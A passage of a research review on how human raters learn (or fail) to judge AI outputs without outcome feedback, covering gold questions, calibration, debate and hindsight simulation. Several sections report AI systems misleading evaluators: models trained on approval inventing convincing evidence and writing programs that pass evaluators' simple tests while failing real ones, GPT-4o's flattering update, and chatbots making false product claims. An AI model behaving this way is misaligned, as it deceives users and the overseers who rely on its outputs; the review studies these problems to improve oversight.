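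The experts' agreement with the majority hardly changed over time. Duggan and colleagues say this is expected because experts have little left to learn. The experts' own votes also determined the accepted answers, so the experts presumably had no answers to learn from while voting. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether feedback helps experts.

### Whether the gains last

Most of these experiments ended within days, and many within an hour. The workers who learned to recognise butterflies answered only ten questions after their feedback stopped. Liu and colleagues found that workers who started out accurate stayed accurate through the session, but they still got a score after every 20 questions and could lose the job. Dow and colleagues did not measure long-term learning.

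More recent evidence comes from software testing, where crowdworkers test programs and report faults. *More than a Judge* (2026) gave testers AI-written comments on their reports. Their revised reports improved, as did their first reports on a new task and on a later application. The paper calls the transfer "partial but meaningful". This tests more than memory, because the testers had to apply the advice to a different program. But the study doesn't separate testing skill from report writing, since a tester can learn to describe faults the way an assessor prefers without finding more of them.

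### What gold questions miss

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which deals with people who compare AI responses, explains why a gold question must have a clear answer. If thoughtful people would split evenly over which response is better, the requester can't tell whether a worker thought about the question or guessed. The paper also says that gold questions should look like the other questions and come from the same distribution. These requirements conflict whenever many of the real comparisons are close, because a requester who keeps only the clear ones learns only how workers do on easy cases.

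*How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on relatively hard tasks, but that there was very little difference on easy ones. A worker who scores 95% on easy gold questions could therefore reasonably conclude that she is right about 95% of the time, even if her accuracy on difficult questions is 60%. Liu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing questions that people tended to get wrong if they had misunderstood the guidelines. The answers were still unambiguous, so the questions tested knowledge of the rules more than judgment.

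Workers may also learn to recognise the gold questions. *Let's Keep It Safe* (2019) covers interfaces for people who judge whether an AI system's actions are safe. Some versions reuse the same few gold questions for unsafe actions, and according to the paper, workers could memorise them. One remedy is to keep changing the details so that remembering an old answer doesn't help. Another is to write more questions, but each takes an expert's time.

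Too few gold questions make scores unreliable. Under Liu and colleagues' rule of at least 80% on the last ten gold questions, a worker with 90% long-run accuracy would fail a given check about 7% of the time by chance, and a worker with 70% accuracy would pass about 38% of the time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, and warns that too few make the system easier for workers to exploit.

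Finally, some gold answers are wrong. The six ultrasound experts each matched their group's majority on 77% to 91% of the test clips, so a gold set made from one expert's answers would have been flawed. If a tenth of the gold answers are wrong, a perfect worker will score 90%, and a worker who has learned to make the same mistakes will score 100%. Showing workers the gold answers teaches them those mistakes.

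### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Requesters who have no gold answers often look at whether workers agree. Le and colleagues point out that workers may agree for reasons other than being correct, such as sharing a cultural bias, reading an ambiguous question the same way, or cheating together. Telling workers what the majority thinks adds another reason, because it encourages them to give the same answer.

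Suppose raters answer 80 ordinary questions and 20 misleading ones, and each rater is independently right on 90% of the ordinary questions and 30% of the misleading ones. On average a rater gets 78 of the 100 right, and any two raters agree on about 77. If the site shows everyone the majority's answer after each question until they all learn to give it, they will get all the ordinary questions right and all the misleading ones wrong. Agreement rises from about 77% to 100%, but accuracy rises only from 78% to 80%. A rater who assumes the majority is correct will think she is always right, even though she is wrong on 20% of the questions.

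In the ultrasound contest, only 195 of the clips used for feedback had answers from the experts. Another 1,991 began without answers and became feedback clips once the best-scoring users mostly agreed on the answers. The app ignored votes from anyone who scored below 80% on recent feedback clips, so a user who was right when the crowd was wrong could lose influence.

There is little sign that this hurt the results overall. The crowd's combined answers matched the experts' majority on 87.9% of test clips, compared with 85.0% for the average expert. On separate streaks, the hardest category, the crowd matched the majority on 50% of clips while the average expert did so on 64%, but with only 36 such clips the gap could be due to chance. It is impossible to say whether crowd-made answers helped or harmed the users without a group that saw only the experts' answers.

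Disagreement among workers can still show which cases are doubtful. When at least 80% of the ultrasound users agreed, their answer matched the experts' 96% of the time. But McNeil and colleagues found no relationship between how much their raters disagreed and how wrong the combined outline was. In some pictures, the low-feedback group's best raters and the high-feedback group missed the same subtle changes in the skin, and disagreement can't reveal errors that raters share.

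Experts can also raise their agreement by talking. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) describes a project in which two experts separately judged whether examples were factually consistent and then reconciled their judgments. Their kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two labels were about equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and the experts would have gone from agreeing on about 74% of examples to about 93%. Some of that gain may come from real corrections, as when one expert pointed out a detail the other had missed, and some from one expert deferring to the other. Kappa would rise by the same amount in both cases.

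Annotators can also converge on an AI system's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, and some saw labels suggested by a language model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which moved the overall mix of labels towards the model's. Models tested against these labels scored much higher than they did against labels from people working without suggestions.

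### Whether confidence improved

Workers in most of these experiments did not report their confidence, so we can't infer their calibration from their better accuracy. In most of the exceptions, confidence rose for doubtful reasons. The workers who saw a language model's suggestions became more confident, but they also moved towards the model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts and non-experts who marked attempts at social influence felt more confident and competent after practice. Their written observations also became more detailed, but agreement between annotators, and between the same person's earlier and later labels, was only moderate. The task is too subjective to tell how much of the added confidence was justified.

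In Dow and colleagues' study, workers who assessed their own reviews rated them 7.9 on average, while the expert rated the same reviews 6.1. The workers' ratings were only weakly related to the expert's. Going through a checklist improved their writing, but they still didn't judge it accurately.

Feedback improved people's calibration in an experiment on recognising AI text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one written by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants picked the passage they thought was human and said how confident they were. Some, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the others learned only their overall result at the end. The researchers knew who had written each passage, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's opinion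 or guidelines.

The group with feedback became more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident. Participants started with wrong ideas about AI writing, including how rigid its style was and how easy it was to read. These ideas would explain the confident errors, because a person who relies on a misleading sign will feel surest when that sign is strongest. They may also explain why feedback worked within 17 pairs when 120 outcomes had failed to help Sieck and Arkes's students. A person who learns that a sign points the other way can reverse it, whereas the students would have had to work out how much weight to give several weak clues.

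It is easier to check whether a text is AI-written than whether an AI answer is good. The passages were only about 100 words long and came from a single 2024 model, so participants may have learned to recognize patterns that newer models don't share. They also received feedback through the last pair, so the experiment didn't test whether they would stay well calibrated without it.

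## How well people judge AI outputs when no outcome comes back

Unlike the researchers in the Czech experiment, a company that hires someone to compare two pieces of tax advice from a chatbot usually doesn't know which one is correct, and that is partly why it pays for the comparison.

### Why the outcomes never reach the rater

After a rater marks the better of two answers about tax, she moves on to the next pair, which may be about cooking. If an accountant later finds a mistake in the answer she preferred, he has no reason to contact her and no easy way to find her. For other requests, such as a condolence letter, no later event will show which answer was better.

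Other outcomes come late and affect somebody else. A rater may approve a program with a security flaw that an attacker discovers a year later at a firm she has never heard of. In the beer distribution game, by contrast, players bore the costs of their own mistakes.

Raters also don't see the consequences of rejecting good advice. If a rater rejects good advice about a back injury, nobody follows it, so nobody learns that it would have worked. For factual questions, an expert can check both answers, much as a hospital can x-ray every patient. But a patient can't follow two contradictory pieces of advice and compare the results.

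Finally, the rater's judgments help produce the answers she sees next. Einhorn and Hogarth's waiter brought about the tips he predicted, and a rater's approval can have a similar effect. In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and of the 40 wrong answers, 30 are clumsy and 10 are smooth. Raters approve 48 of the correct answers, 6 of the clumsy wrong ones and 9 of the smooth wrong ones, or 63 in all.

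Developers then train the model on these approvals. If the model learns no new facts but learns to make all its wrong answers smooth, raters will approve 48 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Approval will rise from 63% to 84%, while the raters' own accuracy will fall from 73% to 52%. Without knowing which answers are right, the company can see only the rise in approval.

### Training a model on approval

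In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to win approval. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve assigned problems. Evaluators judged the models' work without knowing which answers and programs were correct, though the researchers knew.

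The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who were experienced programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares two models' answers. For programs, they had too few human judgments to train on. The students in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest.

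| | Questions, trained on judgments of arguments | Questions, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training. In the first column, evaluators did worse than chance. The last row compares the two versions only on questions that both got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the change. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions with both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

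The evaluators had relied on signs of mistakes that stopped working after the models were trained. The untrained question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one programming example, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's own, while the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

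Kahneman and Klein hold that expert intuition is reliable only when cues have stable relationships to the outcome. Here, training on approval changed those relationships. It changed them most for the cues that evaluators used, because a wrong answer gets more approval when it lacks the signs evaluators look for.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often, so the damage came from rewarding approval rather than from training itself. However, the models were small and dated from 2023, and evaluators given an hour per program might have caught more errors.

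The study provides less evidence about calibration, because evaluators of the programs could expect to earn the most by always claiming certainty. A correct judgment earned $9 if they claimed certainty and $4 if they said 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. Saying 50% earned $2 either way. Someone with an even chance of being right would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by saying 75% and $2 by saying 50%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the stated confidence levels as true probabilities. On the questions, where pay didn't depend on confidence, evaluators approved more wrong answers with complete certainty after the training.

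### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that led it to flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that, among other changes, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

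OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a release, and it went by the users' reactions. After watching two days of wider use, it reversed its decision and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

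OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Willison's blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. A person whose chatbot praises a rash business plan can press thumbs-up at once but may need a year to find out how the plan went. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small preference for agreement could have had a large effect.

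This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake, and it gives no figures. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings.

### How sure people are that an answer is right

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured people's confidence in language models' answers. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects or trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

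People were clearly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, and for all three models they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have been more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The model's explanations didn't convey this information to people.

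The overconfidence may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They spread them evenly from ones the model was unsure of to ones it was sure of, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone used to asking a chatbot easier questions could reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

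People also knew too little to correct the models. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

In a second experiment, 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedged wording made people less confident. Their confidence therefore depended partly on how the model expressed itself.

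Tone can even affect whether people notice errors that they could look up. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. They asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, with the help of Wikipedia or Google, and then checked a subset of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

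| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught at most 57% of the errors in the cautious answers and 9% of those in the authoritative ones. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Hosking and colleagues used the majority judgment of several crowdworkers, which discards errors that only one person noticed. The researchers' own check may also contain mistakes.

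A separate group rated the answers from 1 to 5, and more assertive answers tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Assertive answers may have been better in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone caused the higher scores. But factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusing to answer did, so training a model on such scores only weakly rewards accuracy.

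Raters can't make up for missing outcome feedback by asking the model how sure it is. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current commercial models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. People in quiz experiments show the same pattern.

### Twenty minutes of checking

Raters might do better with more time and an incentive to use it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the freelancers first estimated how likely each was to be correct. Then they read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.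 They earned $17.50 a question, and 39 of them also got $15 for nearly every correct answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 74%, or 73% if they also received a checklist written by GPT-4. They would have done as well by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for those. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Most claims in a wrong answer can be true, so a person who checks several and finds them correct may become surer of a false conclusion.

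Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied far more than those of the people who saw the answers. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the other group, and two got 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

A freelancer who knew that GPT-4 got 75% of its answers right could have been perfectly calibrated overall by giving every answer a 75% chance of being correct. But her estimates would not have helped a company find the wrong answers.

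### What programmers believe about their own speed

A programmer who uses AI gets feedback on whether the program works and how long the job took, but not on how long the same job would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with measured times. The researchers work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI.

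The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Each developer did only about 15 tasks, and the tasks differed, so developers could not easily have seen the slowdown in their own results. The researchers could see it because they had everyone's times and had randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI.

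That result is out of date because AI tools have changed. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Chance could explain either difference, since the plausible ranges are 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and 15% less to 9% more for the second.

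METR considers even these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably left out the work where AI helps most. METR thinks the true gain is likely larger than it measured, so developers who say AI makes them faster may now be right, even if they overstate the gain.

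Developers may know which tasks AI helps with. Using the experiment's data, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI cut times by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, the developers could to some extent tell which tasks AI would speed up more, however well calibrated their estimates were.

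People's own estimates are far higher than the trial results. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI let them work three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The survey can't show how much they exaggerated, because nobody measured their work. METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results for only two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

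METR's own employees gave lower estimates of the gain in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they adjusted their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, they learned from other people's results, as Larrick and Feiler's medical students do. But METR also suggests that its staff may have overreacted to the trial, or do work that AI speeds up less. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long AI-assisted tasks done by seven of its technical staff would have taken without AI. It found gains of about 1.5 to 13 times, but the time without AI was still an estimate.

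### People who judge AI outputs well

Some people are very good at telling AI-written text from human-written text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether each of 300 English articles was written by a person or by AI. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong about only one article. The researchers had given them no special training or feedback.

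This is consistent with the idea that skill needs feedback. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day knows which texts it wrote, because she asked for them. By the time she joins the study, she has read many correctly labeled examples, like Fischhoff and Slovic's volunteers with their marked handwriting samples. The same experience teaches her much less about whether the texts are true.

People can also catch errors of fact. Before their experiment with freelancers, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a chatbot about similar topics. In 72 conversations, the person gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 of these, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also noticed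 contradictions, until training on approval made such contradictions rarer.

### Whether missing feedback is the cause

These studies show that people make many errors and are often overconfident when they judge AI outputs without the answers. But none of the studies compared raters who learned the outcomes of their judgments with raters who didn't, so it is an inference that the missing answers cause the errors.

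Wen and colleagues' evaluators lacked the answers both before and after the model's training, so missing feedback can't by itself explain why they got worse at judging its outputs. The training had also changed the outputs. Feedback might have warned the evaluators that the signs they usually relied on no longer worked, but nobody tested that.

People may also misjudge AI outputs for reasons other than missing feedback. Steyvers and colleagues' participants often didn't know the subject, Wen and colleagues' evaluators had little time, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers may not have looked anything up. Recchia and colleagues gave participants time and, in some cases, extra pay for correct answers, but the participants still did no better than the model. In laboratory studies, people who saw outcomes sometimes corrected a general bias but seldom learned a complicated rule. If raters are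 similar, seeing outcomes might help them learn to trust a model less overall, but not which of its answers to distrust.

The Czech experiment is the best evidence that feedback would help, but signs of AI writing may be much easier to learn than signs of a false claim.

It is also unclear how well these findings apply to today's models, because Wen, Steyvers, Hosking, Recchia and their colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. If a newer model is wrong on one question in 50 instead of one in four, a person who trusts it completely will be right 98% of the time. But a rater who learned the outcome of every answer would see only about two errors per hundred answers, so she would be slow to learn what errors look like, much as forecasters are with hail. If developers also train the next model on her corrected ratings, the errors she has learned to spot should become rarer, and those that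 remain may look different.

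## Ways to supply raters of AI with a missing outcome

Researchers have tried to give raters the outcomes they usually lack by simulating what would have happened, planting errors, and choosing tasks whose results can be checked without relying on a rater's opinion.

### Rating after the consequences

A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how her purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. If developers train the chatbot on such ratings, it can earn more approval by making shoppers too hopeful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, moved the rating to after the purchase. They call the method hindsight simulation, and it works like this:

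1. A shopper asks a chatbot about three televisions. She needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest set that has it. The chatbot has a table of every set's features, which she can't see.
2. She buys one of the sets or leaves.
3. A simulation works out the result, such as whether the set she bought has 8K resolution.
4. Knowing the result, she compares this chatbot with another shop's and picks the one that served her better.
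5. Developers train the chatbot on these choices, as they would on ordinary ratings.

During training, Liang and colleagues had a language model play the shopper and simulate the results. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three kinds of advice (shopping, restaurants and online courses). As a check, they had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority's in all ten.

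Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people, each of whom made one purchase decision. Half used a chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and half used one trained on ratings given in hindsight. They scored each decision as −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the person bought nothing. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

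| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People were equally pleased with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Some of the bad purchases came from outright false statements. In one simulated conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the chatbot's table didn't list that television's resolution.

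Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising her hopes. In tests with simulated shoppers, one model's average decision score was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings. After training on hindsight ratings, it was 0.18 with a large model as the simulator and 0.12 with a much smaller one.

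This argument applies better to flattery than to ignorance. If the chatbot and the simulator both wrongly treat two drugs as safe together, the simulated patient will come to no harm and the rater will approve the advice. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the products, so a table determined whether each one met the shopper's needs.

The simulated shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study also learned only about the product they had bought. One wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained in hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The shopper bought it and found that it had adjustable racks. She had no reason to complain because she never learned about the cheaper model, just as a personnel manager never sees how rejected applicants would have done. Liang and colleagues also tried giving shoppers the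 full information, but a real shopper would have to research every product she turned down to get it.

Hindsight simulation improves the ratings but not the rater's skill, because she no longer has to predict the outcome and so gets no practice at it.

### Planting errors among real outputs

A company can test its raters' unaided judgment by hiding known errors in the items they normally rate. These items resemble the gold questions given to crowdworkers, except that everything apart from the planted error is real.

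In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) took an AI system that scores teaching videos and changed some of its scores by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, including the changed scores, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them that the system could be wrong, but not that some of its scores had been changed.

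The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the planted two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%). They seldom revised their own scores, whether the system's score was planted or correct, which limited the harm a planted score could do.

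Dong and colleagues were measuring how well experts detected errors, and they did not tell the experts in either round which errors they had missed. A company could give its raters that feedback, as long as it also told them which correct outputs they had rejected.

The method depends on an accurate answer key. Here one researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI system's comments and the experts' ratings, which had agreed only moderately. Dong and colleagues also dropped 8 of their 34 planted errors because the experts' consensus was unclear or the error took outside knowledge to spot. The remaining 26 were a fairer test but probably an easier one.

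One of the videos shows what such screening leaves out. Its narrator put the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He notes that nobody knows how his errors compare with those in real papers. If companies plant mostly false statements because these are easy to write, raters will get little practice with omissions like the one that cost the dishwasher buyer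 $180.

### Questions whose answers the rater doesn't know

Researchers can also hide a whole answer they know. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, took turns as judges and debaters. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story she hadn't read. In some sessions, two people who had read it argued for opposing answers. In others, called consultancies, a single reader argued for an answer that was right half the time. The judge could ask questions, and she gave a probability each round until she chose to stop.

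Her score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time she extended the session. With no extensions, she would score −1 for saying 50% and about −6.6 for saying 99% and being wrong.

| Who argued | Judge was right | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| One person | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
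| Two copies of GPT-4 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

(The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping judgments into 10-point bins.)

The second row shows how much overconfidence can lower a score. The judges were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24. About 0.2 of that was the penalty for extra rounds, and even without it they did slightly worse than someone who always said 50%. Someone with the same accuracy who always said 74% would have averaged about −0.83.

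Judges saw the correct answer after every session, and the whole team met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The judges were still overconfident when they felt surest. In the debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time.

This is weak evidence that outcome feedback fails. Every judge received it, so there is no comparison group. The 413 sessions come to about 22 per person, which is too few for a judge to notice that she is right only 88% of the time when she says she is 95% sure. A trend over time would not settle the question either, because Michael and colleagues introduced the consultancies and the AI debaters months after the study began, and the participants also changed.

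Hearing an opponent's arguments may improve calibration more than the answers do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges gave their confidence before and after hearing the arguments. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy. Only the debate judges ended up better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that accuracy and calibration varied less among 21 judges in debates than in consultancies, mainly because their results varied so much when a consultant argued for the wrong answer.

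An unfamiliar science fiction story is convenient for testing debate because judges have no prior opinion about it. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge started out 45% to 55% confident in each answer. Raters of medical or legal answers often start with beliefs, some of them wrong, and Michael and colleagues say they did not test debate under those conditions.

### Letting a machine or an event decide

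For some work, the outcome can come from outside the laboratory. A company could ask raters to judge a program, then run tests on it and tell the raters within minutes whether it worked. But if the tests are as simple as the ones that Wen and colleagues' model learned to pass, the feedback will teach raters to trust faulty programs.

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, which leaves less room for error. But somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement being proved means the same as the original question. If a model defines a term so that nothing fits the definition, it can prove almost any general claim about things that fit it, because no counterexample can exist.

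Machines can also check parts of an argument. In Michael and colleagues' debates, software highlighted any passage that a debater had copied word for word from the story, so the judge knew it was real but still had to decide what it meant. Michael and colleagues suggest that debates about computer programs should let people run the code.

Forecasts can be checked once the event happens. A rater could give the probability that a model's prediction about an election is right and learn the answer on election night. But many outcomes take months, and most experiments on delayed feedback have found that the delay harms learning, so the company would have to keep her forecasts and later show her a tally of how they turned out. It would also have to choose questions with clear answers, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

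### Rating the steps

When nobody can check a result, a rater may still be able to check how the model reached it. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with mathematics problems in 2023. They paid people to mark about 800,000 individual steps in a model's solutions, then trained one reward model on these marks and another only on whether the final answers were right. For each new problem, each reward model chose one of many attempted solutions. The one trained on steps chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other. The two had learned from different sets of solutions, which may explain some of the gap.

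Lightman and colleagues often gave raters convincing solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Such a solution must contain a mistake, so a rater who approves every step has missed one. The company can use this to check its raters, but only on problems with known answers. On other problems, a rater who marks steps learns no more about her own accuracy than one who marks results.

Small errors also compound over a long chain of steps. If a rater is right about each step 98% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she will judge every step of a 20-step argument correctly only about two times in three. Michael and colleagues describe a worse problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in debates about physics puzzles in 2020. A dishonest debater could build a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could confidently point to the faulty step.

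### The trouble with feedback on easy questions

If a company knows the right answer to a question, it can train the model on that answer without a rater's opinion. It needs raters for the questions it can't answer, but it can't tell them whether they judged those correctly. Feedback on checkable questions is therefore useful mainly if it improves raters' judgment of the rest.

There is some reason to expect calibration learned on one set of questions to carry over to others, because a habit of overstating one's confidence may be the same whatever the subject. The gains from the Good Judgment Project's training and from Niu and Harvey's feedback lasted when people answered new questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that judges were about equally accurate after two versions of a debate, and takes this as a sign that the benefit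 of debate extends to related subtopics. However, the uncertainty in that comparison ran from 15 points worse to 13 points better, and the study concerned arguments, not outcomes.

All of these people moved to questions much like the ones they had practised on. Little or nothing carried over when the new task differed more, as it did for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quiz takers and for weather forecasters answering general knowledge questions.

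An experiment on recognising AI text suggests that feedback on one task may not help raters with another. Milička and colleagues found that people who saw the answers got 65% of the pairs right, against 55% for people who didn't. Both groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a scale of 1 to 7, so feedback hadn't made people more modest. It had taught them which signs of AI writing to trust, and that wouldn't help them judge an answer about tax.

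Carry-over could even do harm, because questions with known answers tend to be easier. In this invented example, a rater is 80% confident about everything:

| | Checkable questions | Uncheckable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share she gets right | 90% | 60% |
| Overconfidence before training | −10 points | +20 points |
| Confidence after feedback on the checkable ones | 90% | 90% |
| Overconfidence after training | 0 | +30 points |

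The feedback was accurate, and the rater learned the right lesson from it. But if she applies that lesson everywhere, her judgment gets worse on the questions the company hired her to judge.

Harder training questions, like the deceptive ones that Arkes and colleagues used, would reduce this problem. But to match the training's difficulty to the job's, the company would need to know how often raters are wrong about questions nobody can check.

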